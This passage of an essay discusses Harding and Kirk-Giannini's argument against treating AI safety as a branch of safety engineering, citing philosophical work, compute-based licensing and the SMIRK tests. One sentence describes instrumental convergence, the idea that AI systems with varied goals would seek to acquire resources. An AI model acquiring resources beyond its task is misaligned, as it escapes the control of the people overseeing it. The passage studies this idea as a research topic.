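Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against treating AI safety as part of safety engineering, a step beyond closer collaboration between the fields. They define AI safety by its purpose, so research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems.

They argue that calling AI safety a branch of engineering would add nothing to their own definition if it meant only that both fields try to prevent harm. It must therefore mean that research counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and analysing risks. But much research that aims to reduce harm from AI does not recognisably use those methods.

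Their examples include philosophical work on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. They also mention work on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals would give a system similar reasons to acquire resources, and proposals to license models based on the computing power used to train them. An engineering definition would exclude all of this from the field, and they worry that funders and policymakers would then pay less attention to it.

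Alignment's philosophical arguments explain the lack of contact better than its licensing proposals do. Safety engineers have long worked with regulators on who may put a product into service, and Feakins and colleagues count management and organisational culture as part of the field. A licence to train a large model has something in common with approval for a new type of aircraft. Arguments about the goals an intelligent machine could have are much further from anything in ISO 26262.

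Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not oppose applying lessons from safety engineering to AI development, and the claim they criticise is a stronger one. They agree that much technical work on AI safety already counts as engineering, including research on distribution shift and badly specified rewards. Their definition of AI safety research would also bring the two fields closer together. By that definition, the people who tested whether SMIRK could recognise a construction worker were doing AI safety research, because they were trying to prevent harm from an AI system.
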